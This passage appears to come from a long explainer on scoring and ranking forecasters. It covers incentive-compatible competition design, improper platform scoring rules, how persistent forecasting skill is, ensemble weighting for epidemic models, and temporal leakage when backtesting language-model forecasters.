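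Jonkers and colleagues tested their scores in four simulated settings, each with the true forecast and four wrong ones. Their versions of the CRPS, Brier, logarithmic and quantile scores ranked the true forecast first in all four. Some earlier scores calculate the adjustment from the forecast being evaluated, which lets a wrong forecast influence its own penalty. Several of these scores ranked the true forecast second, and three ranked it last in one setting.

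The method requires that, given what the researchers know about a patient, when the patient leaves is unrelated to when the event happens. If patients leave because they are getting worse for reasons that the data don't include, the true forecast may no longer score best, and researchers generally can't detect this from the observed data. Forecasting platforms could have the same problem if they cancel questions because an event looks increasingly likely.

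No adjustment can test forecasts about the period after the cut-off. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest time horizons. A system's leaderboard position is therefore much better evidence of how well it forecasts a few weeks ahead than a few years ahead.

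## How competing for rank changes what forecasters report

Adjusting for difficulty does not help if forecasters misreport their beliefs. Under a proper score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. But most competitions reward only the people at the top of the ranking, and forecasters can often improve their chances of finishing there by misreporting.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Ruth and Sam forecast one event, and whoever has the better Brier score wins a prize. Ruth believes the event has an 80% chance, and Sam believes 90%. If both are honest, Ruth wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier score gets worse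 by 0.0225.

Sam can anticipate this and say 97%. Each then has a reason to go higher than the other, until both say 100%. If a coin toss settles ties, each now has a 50% chance of the prize. Neither gains by lowering their forecast, because that would cut Ruth's chance to 20% and Sam's to 10%. They would also both say 100% if they believed 55% and 99%, so the organiser would learn almost nothing from their forecasts.

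Real forecasters usually care about accuracy as well as winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled people who want both a good proper score and a better score than their rival. These forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe, so they can look overconfident even if their private beliefs are well calibrated. A decision maker who knows how much they exaggerate can recover those beliefs, but one who treats the reports as their true beliefs will be overconfident too.

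### Standing out from the field

Forecasters try this in practice. Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict US college basketball games. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams and can submit two sets of forecasts. The statistician Andrew Landgraf won in 2017. His employer, Battelle, reported in *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* that he beat more than 440 competitors.

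In an interview with Kaggle, quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf explained that he had simulated the games and his rivals' entries 10,000 times and looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five, which won prizes. He estimated that his honest forecasts would have had a 15% chance of a prize, and that his optimised pair of entries had a 25% chance. Part of that gain may have come from submitting two different entries. Both figures come from his own model, and one victory can't confirm them.

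*To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition* (2016) simulated the same contest and showed how badly honest forecasts can do when everyone is well informed. Each of 900 simulated competitors forecast 63 games using the true odds plus random noise, which ranged from none for the first competitor to a lot for the last. Over 700 simulated tournaments, competitors with less noise had better average ranks, but the 88 with the least noise never won any prize money. Their forecasts were nearly identical, so their scores were too, and in each tournament at least five of the noisier competitors beat them all by luck.

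When the 900 competitors instead pushed their forecasts towards 0% or 100% by different amounts, the one who didn't exaggerate at all won the most money and came first about half the time. That competitor had the least extreme forecasts, and so had the best score whenever the favourites did a little worse than expected. A forecaster who wants to win therefore needs to differ from the others, and exaggeration is only one way to do so.

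When forecasters compete to predict a quantity, the misreport that most improves their chance of winning can be very small. Witkowski and colleagues consider three people who all know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and who compete to name the closest value. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them switches to 0.499, that person wins almost half the time, but switching to 0 would win only a quarter of the time.

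### Why no fixed rule can remove the incentive

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic competition is strictly incentive compatible. A competition is deterministic if the forecasts and outcomes determine the winner, with any ties broken by a fixed rule. It is strictly incentive compatible if reporting honestly always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report.

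Suppose there is one yes/no event and everyone else has already submitted a forecast. For any number Ruth reports, there are only four possibilities:

- she wins whatever happens
- she wins only if the event happens
- she wins only if it doesn't happen
- she never wins.

Ruth can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many possibilities, so at least two probabilities must lead to the same one. If she believes one of those two probabilities, she has no reason to report it rather than the other. With more events, there are more possibilities but still finitely many, so the argument still works.

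The theorem rules out a strict preference for honesty, meaning that an honest report does better than any other. It does not imply that forecasters gain by lying in every deterministic competition. For example, a competition that always gives the prize to the same forecaster gives nobody a reason to lie, but it is useless for finding the best forecaster. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the distortions will be.

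### Choosing the winner by lottery

To make honesty strictly best, the organiser has to introduce chance. Witkowski and colleagues propose the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n forecasters and one event, it works like this:

1. Every forecaster starts with a 1/n chance of winning.
2. Once the outcome is known, the organiser calculates everyone's Brier score.
3. Each forecaster's chance goes up or down according to how their penalty compares with the others' average.
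4. The organiser draws the winner at random, using these chances.

The formula is

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (others' mean penalty − own penalty)

The chances add up to 1 because the differences cancel out, and none is negative because a Brier penalty is always between 0 and 1. For Ruth and Sam, they are:

| | Ruth (says 80%) | Sam (says 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier penalty if the event happens | 0.04 | 0.01 |
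| Chance of winning | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Brier penalty if it doesn't happen | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Chance of winning | 58.5% | 41.5% |

Ruth believes the event has an 80% chance, so her overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 48.5% + 0.2 × 58.5%, or 50.5%. Saying 95% would now lower it to 49.4%. Her chance of winning is an amount she can't influence minus half her Brier penalty, so she maximises it by minimising her expected penalty. This is true whatever Sam reports, and even if Ruth thinks he knows more than she does.

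The subtraction comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments between forecasters. Using division instead, so that each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to 1 minus their Brier penalty, would not keep forecasters honest. Someone who believes the probability is 50%, and faces one rival who reports 100%, would have a 71% chance of winning by reporting 50% and a 74% chance by reporting 80%.

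The drawback of ELF is that it only slightly favours the better forecaster. If the true probability is 80%, and Ruth reports exactly that while Sam is off by ten percentage points, Ruth wins only 50.5% of the time. Even someone who knows the outcome in advance has only a 62.5% chance of beating a rival who reports 50%. With 100 forecasters, nobody can have more than a 2% chance of winning.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no other strictly incentive-compatible mechanism gives the more accurate forecaster a higher chance of winning than theirs does, as long as it treats both forecasters alike, changes smoothly with their forecasts and never favours the less accurate one. They also show that, under similar conditions, no strictly incentive-compatible mechanism can favour the forecaster with the better logarithmic score, because that score has no upper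 limit.

### One lottery for every question

If the organiser applies ELF to many questions by averaging each forecaster's chances of winning, the better forecaster's advantage stays about the same however many questions there are. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a variant, I-ELF, which runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win.

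I-ELF can need a very large number of questions to identify the better forecaster. In the section on luck, forecasters A and B say 70% and 60% about events that all have a 70% chance. Under I-ELF, A has a 50.5% chance of winning each lottery. After 660 questions, A has about a 60% chance of having won more lotteries than B, but a 99.7% chance of having the better mean Brier score. I-ELF needs about 7,100 questions to give A an 80% chance of the prize. In this example, the lotteries add so much noise that I-ELF needs roughly 120 times as many questions as an ordinary ranking of honest forecasts to identify the better forecaster equally reliably.

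I-ELF also requires forecasters to see the questions as independent, so that learning about one would not change their beliefs about the others or about how well their rivals will do on them. Questions about the same election would violate this condition. Winning one more lottery matters only if the competition is otherwise close. If Ruth thinks the competition will probably be close if a certain party wins and one-sided if it loses, she has a reason to overstate the party's chances, because doing well matters more to her if it wins. ELF stays strictly incentive compatible even when the questions are related.

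Lotteries remove the incentive to gamble only if forecasters want the lottery's prize. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a reputation for having the best score may be worth more than the money. Someone who can publicise a high score still has a reason to gamble for it, and with many competitions to choose from, they can publicise only their successes. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, though organisers might then have to offer larger prizes.

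### A platform rule that was improper

Sempere and Lawsen also proved that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other platforms built by Cultivate Labs was improper, a problem that affects even forecasters who only want a good expected score.

Like the Accuracy Score in the last section, the rule multiplied a forecaster's mean daily Brier score by the share of days with an active forecast. It counted days only until the question resolved, so if a year-long question resolved after two weeks, those two weeks counted as much as a full year would have.

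Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and, if the event hasn't happened, 0% afterwards. Their expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The penalty for overstating the probability is spread over 52 weeks, while the penalty for understating it isn't. The best report is therefore 74%, even though the true probability is 10%. Reporting 74% instead of 10% lowers the expected score from 0.081 to 0.026. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change the best report, because the forecaster can't control the crowd's score.

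The distortion can be even larger. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterward, the best report on that day is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% because of an arithmetic error.

Researchers noticed a pattern like this in a question on Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's probability started very high and then fell. They don't think forecasters were deliberately exploiting the rule. Forecasters may have learned from the feedback in their scores, but one question can't rule out an honest mistake.

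The solution is to fix each day's weight in advance. If a year-long question resolves after two weeks, those two weeks should count for only 2/52 of the question. The best report in the example is then 10%. In 2016, Metaculus changed how it treats early resolutions (*New scoring system*, 2016). It now gives a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, and includes those days in the average (*Scores FAQ*). This surprises users, because a correct forecast can get a small score.

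Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that other participants had voted not to correct it. By 2021, Good Judgment's in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule. Good Judgment Open's Accuracy Score is proper only if it measures participation as a share of the question's scheduled length.

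The flaw mattered because Good Judgment recruited new superforecasters from the top 2% on Good Judgment Open. It also raised doubts about the Good Judgment Project's practice of pushing its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, since the rule sometimes rewards this even when the original forecasts are correct. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was probably small. In their examples, exploiting the rule was worth 10% to 20% of the score, while Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team.

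A proper scoring rule can't make forecasters care about scores they will receive years later. On a CSET-Foretell question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit by January 2025, one of the platform's top forecasters commented that a "yes" would earn a lot of points, while the question could resolve "no" only years later, when the forecaster expected not to care about the score any more.

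### Copying, sabotage and silence

Relative scores can also reward copying other forecasters, even when the scores are proper. Suppose a score subtracts the other forecasters' mean Brier penalty, and two people have said 60% and 80%. A third person who copies their average, 70%, will beat their mean penalty by 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Anyone competing for the highest total therefore gains by copying the crowd on every question. Sempere and Lawsen thought this strategy could take a new user into the top 100 on Metaculus within a few months, under the points system of the time. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

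A forecaster could improve their relative score by opening fake accounts and submitting terrible forecasts from them. Withholding information is a more common problem. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing didn't benefit them. Nine of the top ten had commented on at most 21% of the questions they forecast.

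BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, agreed that forecasters have a reason to keep useful facts to themselves. But he pointed out that everyone can see their probabilities, which makes it hard to mislead others while forecasting honestly.

### How much longer competitions help

Gambling is most attractive in short competitions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments in which one player knew the exact distribution behind each outcome and 30 others made errors. With five questions, the informed player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly, 16.2% by distorting one forecast and 17.3% by distorting two. With more than about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

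A large field can offset this. In another of their simulations, with 100 players and 30 questions, the perfectly informed player finished in the top five about 10% of the time. Some groups of less accurate players, whose forecasts were centred slightly away from the true value, did so about 15% of the time.

A simpler example shows the effect of a longer competition. Suppose 100 forecasters know that every event has a 70% chance of happening. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. The table shows how often one of them would win outright by reporting a higher probability on every question while the others report 70%.

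| Probability reported | 10 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 38% | 11% | less than 0.1% |
| 71% | 38% | 46% | 35% |

With 1,000 questions, a forecaster who says 80% has almost no chance of winning, but one who says 71% still has a far better chance than an honest forecaster. Adding questions therefore makes the most useful exaggeration smaller. This helps people who use the forecasts, since an error of one percentage point hardly matters to them. It improves the ranking less, because the winner in this example knows no more than the other 99 forecasters.

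Organisers can also spread prizes more widely. BenRoesch recommended avoiding top-heavy rewards and said that Cultivate Labs had found random prizes somewhat helpful. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. It calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. The expected square of a total equals the square of the expected total plus the variance. For a forecaster who is better than the field, the squared expected total grows with the square of the number of questions, while the variance grows only in proportion to the number, so adding variance helps less and less as the number of questions grows. The argument is weaker for an average forecaster, whose expected total is zero and who can win money only by luck.

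### When exaggeration improves the average

Misreporting to win can even improve a group's combined forecast. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, studied contests in which people name a single value and the closest one wins. Each person has one piece of shared information and one piece of private information. Honest forecasters all use the shared information, so any error in it remains in the average. Competitors exaggerate their private information to stand out, which makes the average more accurate than if they had been honest.

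Something similar can happen with probabilities. The two rain forecasters described earlier each saw one of two clues and honestly reported 70% or 30%, and the average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. If they exaggerate to 85% and 15%, the average's score improves to 0.171, because two favourable clues together justify more confidence than either does alone.

Witkowski and colleagues reply that organisers don't have to use a simple average. Methods that push the average towards 0% or 100% consistently do better in practice. In the rain example, someone who knows both forecasters are honest can turn an average of 70% into the correct 90% and an average of 30% into the correct 10%, which gives the combined forecast a score of 0.17. Exaggerating also worsens each forecaster's own score, from 0.21 to 0.23, so a ranking would place them both below an honest forecaster who had seen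 only one clue.

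## Whether past scores predict future accuracy

A ranking describes forecasters' accuracy on questions that have already resolved. A long enough track record can settle whether Anna was more accurate than Ben on those questions, but someone deciding whose forecast to use tomorrow needs to know whether she will be more accurate on the next ones. Her past scores can help predict that only if her skill lasts, the next questions resemble the old ones, and she made the old forecasts without any knowledge of the outcomes.

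### How long skill lasts in people

People's forecasting skill persists, though less than one season's results suggest. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed the evidence and reanalysed data from the Good Judgment Project. They split each of 515 forecasters' questions into two random halves, and difficulty-adjusted Brier scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74. The rank correlation between one season's leaderboard and the next was only 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for another. Among people who traded in prediction markets and competed on earnings, it was 0.25 and 0.18.

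The figures for halves and seasons aren't strictly comparable, partly because the leaderboard used the median score for questions people skipped. But some of the drop is probably real. Both random halves cover the same months, so someone who happened to judge events in that period correctly benefits in both. A new season has new events, and people may also lose interest or improve.

Differences in accuracy between forecasters seem to persist partly because of effort. Scores for people's last forecast on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between the halves, compared with 0.68 for their first forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that this is because accurate last forecasts depend on updating, and some people consistently update more than others.

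Skill also carries over imperfectly to different kinds of questions. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, which the review summarises, the correlation between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty was 0.39, and the correlation between their calibration on short-term and long-term questions was 0.53.

### Regression to the mean

Forecasters with extreme scores in one season tend to have less extreme scores in the next. If the mean and the spread of the field's scores stay the same, and r is the correlation between seasons, then

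expected next score = field's mean + r × (this season's score − field's mean)

Suppose the field's mean Brier score is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the correlation r between seasons is 0.44. A forecaster who scored 0.14 this season should expect about 0.174 next season, and one who scored 0.26 should expect about 0.226. Both should expect to move toward the mean even though their skill hasn't changed, because luck helped the first and hurt the second this season, and neither can count on the same luck next season.

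The Good Judgment Project promoted the top 2% of each group to superforecaster. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% in the example average 0.127 and should average 0.168 the next season. About one in seven of them would finish in the top 2% again, compared with one in fifty by luck alone, so the ranking is useful even though most of them drop out of the top group.

Real superforecasters did better than this. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they maintained high accuracy across hundreds of questions, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean" two years in a row. But the project also put them into elite teams, and working with other strong forecasters may have improved their forecasts enough to offset the regression. The result is good evidence that selecting people and then supporting them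 works, but it doesn't show how much of their skill would have lasted without the teams.

### Past scores against other signs of skill

Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than anything else Atanasov and Himmelstein tested. The table gives the strength of each predictor's correlation with Brier scores. When a predictor is based on forecasts, it and the Brier scores are calculated from different questions.

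| Sign of skill | Strength of correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Good Brier scores | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| Small updates | 0.45 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

The second sign, the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's, is useful because an organiser can measure it as soon as a few people have answered, without waiting for outcomes. The correlation is still 0.52 when calculated from first forecasts alone. The sign relies on the crowd being more accurate than most of its members, as it usually is, so an organiser can't use it to identify someone who disagrees with the crowd and is right.

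These correlations come from volunteers answering mostly geopolitical and economic questions, and Atanasov and Himmelstein note that there is much less evidence from other fields.

### Models that trade places

The ranking of forecasting models can change within weeks. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best relative score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later its relative score was the worst. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar reversal for another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, during the Omicron wave.

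The ranking also depends on how far ahead the models forecast. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a comparison of models on epidemic data, found that the general-purpose model Chronos-2 did best at short horizons and another, TimesFM, at medium and long ones. A single ranking that averages over horizons may therefore put a model first that is best at none of them. The study measured the errors of single-valued forecasts, not proper scores for distributions, but the same problem applies to both.

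Relative accuracy also varies by country. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, the median of the submitted case forecasts beat three-quarters of the individual models in 22 of 32 countries but beat all of them in only 3. At least one model did better in each of the other 29 countries, but a user would have had to know in advance which one to choose.

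### Weighting forecasters by past scores

If past scores predict future ones, giving better forecasters more weight should improve a combined forecast. The gain is often small, though, and wrong weights can worsen the forecast by more than the right weights would improve it. Suppose two forecasters' probabilities differ from the true ones by independent errors that average zero. The first forecaster's errors add 0.01 to the expected Brier score, and the second's add 0.02. The table shows how much the errors in a weighted average of their forecasts add to the expected score.

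| Weights | Added to the expected Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Two-thirds on the better forecaster (the best choice) | 0.0067 |
| Equal | 0.0075 |
| Two-thirds on the worse forecaster | 0.0100 |

Compared with equal weights, favoring the better forecaster gains 0.0008 and favoring the worse one loses 0.0025. An evaluator who uses these weights must therefore identify the better forecaster more than 75% of the time to beat a simple average.

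Ray and colleagues tested weighting on the Hub's forecasts. They measured each model's weighted interval score over the previous 12 weeks relative to a baseline, kept the ten best models, and set

weight ∝ exp(−θ × relative score)

With θ = 0, all ten models get equal weight. With θ = 5, a model with a relative score of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 1.0. Each week, θ was set to the value that would have worked best over the recent past.

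During development, weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then fixed the method and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. It again beat the unweighted median for deaths, but did worse for cases. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so case counts gave good death models a reliable early signal, and those models stayed accurate. Case models had no similar signal, and the weights kept shifting towards models just before they failed. One of the best case models also stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, and much of its weight went to Karlen-pypm.

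Results for influenza forecasts are similar. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared six weighted ensembles with the unweighted median over three US seasons. The table gives three of the weighted ensembles' national scores, each divided by the unweighted median's score, so a number below 1 means weighting helped.

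| Ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted median, last 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, last 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, last 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In every season, at least one of the six weighted ensembles beat the unweighted median, but picking the best of six afterwards makes weighting look better than it is, just as a leaderboard overstates its winner's skill. The ensemble with the best score in 2024–25 had done more than twice as badly as the unweighted median two years earlier. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may be the better choice until one weighted method does well consistently.

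Weights based on longer records can improve forecasts. In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, weights that used only a few data points brought no improvement, while weights based on 31 weeks of data reduced the typical score by 23%. The gain didn't grow steadily with the amount of data, and it varied between the quantities forecast.

The case for weighting by past accuracy looks stronger for human forecasters. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to polls that asked for probabilities. Market prices, which give more influence to traders who have made money, beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But Pavel Atanasov told Penn Today that team polls were the most accurate method once the researchers combined the forecasts with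 statistical algorithms. Such algorithms do more than weight people by past accuracy, so weighting alone doesn't explain the result.

### Records made after the event

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so researchers often backtest a method, which means testing it on past events as if it were forecasting them at the time. This works only if the method uses no information from after the forecast date. Even official statistics can contain such information, because they may be revised later. Ray and colleagues used the COVID-19 counts available each week, because later revisions could dramatically change which models seemed best. A method that learns its weights from revised counts has an advantage it wouldn't have had in real time.

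Language models are harder to test this way because their training data contains so much about how past events turned out. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak.

The choice of test questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model tested in 2025 could deduce that the answer is "no" from the fact that the question has already resolved, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a test set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in a way that could reveal the answer, as had at least 10% in another by Tao and colleagues. Questions written afterwards from news stories have a related flaw, because journalists report what happened much more often than what didn't. On four-choice questions of this kind, a small language model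 from 2021 that had been trained on similar questions was right up to 80% of the time without looking anything up, compared with 25% for guessing.

Search can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. Pages change after their publication date, and search engines rank old pages by current interest. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

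El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they ran searches limited to dates before the question opened. On Google, at least one page revealed major later information for 71% of the questions and the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some leaks were subtle. For example, a search on whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024 returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

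They then gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025.

| Pages provided | Mean Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Pages with major leaks or the answer | 0.108 |

On these questions, legitimate search results hardly helped, and nearly all the apparent skill came from leaks. The study used only questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. The same model also judged which pages leaked the answer, although its labels mostly agreed with human ones. Leaks could distort rankings because systems search in different ways. A system that reads more pages will probably find more leaks, and so may rank higher without forecasting any better.

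A model's training data are a third route. Developers publish a cutoff date for these data, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the date is guidance for users and doesn't guarantee that the data contain nothing later. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the events being forecast, or using only events after the model's release.

### Measuring and removing leakage

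The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score. Models legitimately know more about events soon after their cutoff, so their accuracy can fall on later questions even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of ordinary test data can separate this effect from leakage without outside information, such as a comparable model that hasn't seen the answers.

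They also show why partial leaks matter so much. Suppose leaked information moves an honest forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. The Brier penalty is then

(1 − w)² × honest penalty

A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the outcome removes three-quarters of the penalty. For example, if an event happens after an honest forecast of 40%, the penalty is 0.36, but a leak that moves the forecast to 70% cuts it to 0.09. Leaks reduce the penalty most for surprising events, which separate good forecasters from bad ones.

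Zhang and Stadie tested ways of measuring leakage by training two copies of a language model on the same material, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of past forecasting questions. One such document per question improved that copy's mean Brier score by about 0.01. Using 64 per question improved it by 0.063 overall and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions.

One of their methods looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, while memorised answers stop there. The method detected the leak they had planted, but the drop was about twice as large as the leak's average benefit per question. Most of the planted answers were "no", so the model learned to say "no" too often and its later forecasts got worse. The drop is therefore a sign of contamination, but its size can't simply be added back to the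 score.

Among the commercial and open models tested with these methods, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest evidence of leakage. Its advantage over forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the questions came before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant drop of 0.034. Five models that had looked contaminated on the simple check showed no significant leakage when compared with a well-matched model, but those tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10. The gap between superforecasters and the best AI system on ForecastBench was 0.017 in early 2026, so leakage too small for these tests to detect could still change a ranking.

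Other researchers try to remove leaks instead of measuring them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's explanation into separate claims and checks when each became known. It found substantial leakage both from a model told only to ignore later events and from one with unfiltered search. Its system, TimeSPEC, allows only verified claims into the final forecast. *TEMPO* (2026) trains models with reinforcement learning to select evidence from before a given date, and treats any leak as a failure. Both approaches seem useful, but something a model remembers could still influence a probability without being written down. A model retrained to avoid leaks also differs slightly from the one people will use.

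### One lucky view of the world

A record can be free of leaks and still mislead if many outcomes depend on the same event. In September 2024, for example, forecasts about US policy in 2025 depended heavily on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have been right or wrong on many questions at once.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Someone secretly picks one of two coins with equal chances. One lands heads two-thirds of the time, the other one-third. Three forecasters then predict a long series of flips of the chosen coin, without learning from the results. The honest one always says 50%, and the other two commit to one coin each. Their expected logarithmic scores per flip are:

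| Forecast of heads | If the coin favours heads | If the coin favours tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score averaged across coins, but never the best for any given coin. Flipping the same coin more times makes this worse, because the lucky forecaster becomes almost certain to win. If someone then picks a new coin, the previous winner has a 50% chance of coming last.

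Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, changing the forecast dates as well as the outcome dates, because otherwise the same election could affect every period. With many competitors, even this method needs many periods to rule out luck. If 100 models each pick a side at random in every period, about 12 of them will be right in all of the first three.

### When the forecaster changes

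A forecaster may have changed by the time enough questions have resolved to judge it. Frutos and colleagues couldn't use one influenza season's scores to weight the next season's models, because teams had submitted different models. AI systems change faster. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers release new models more often and train them on more recent data, which shortens the period between a model's training cutoff and its replacement. This leaves fewer backtest questions whose answers the model couldn't have seen in training, and most of them are short-term.

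A ranking of earlier versions is still evidence about the companies or teams that built them, but it provides limited information about a new version. Suppose that each new version changes a system's expected Brier score relative to a rival by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even if evaluators had an unlimited record for the old version and knew its lead exactly, they could estimate the new version's lead only with a standard error of 0.01. In the earlier example of forecasters who say 70% and 60%, about 85 questions answered by the new version would give the same precision.

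Simulations are one way to test a new model immediately. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models' forecasts of simulated epidemics, whose outcomes can't be in any training data. Across 23 models, accuracy correlated at 0.67 with an index of general capability, so a new model's results on other tests give some indication of how well it will forecast these epidemics. The link to accuracy on real events is much less certain. Among the 17 models also tested on ForecastBench, the correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.88.
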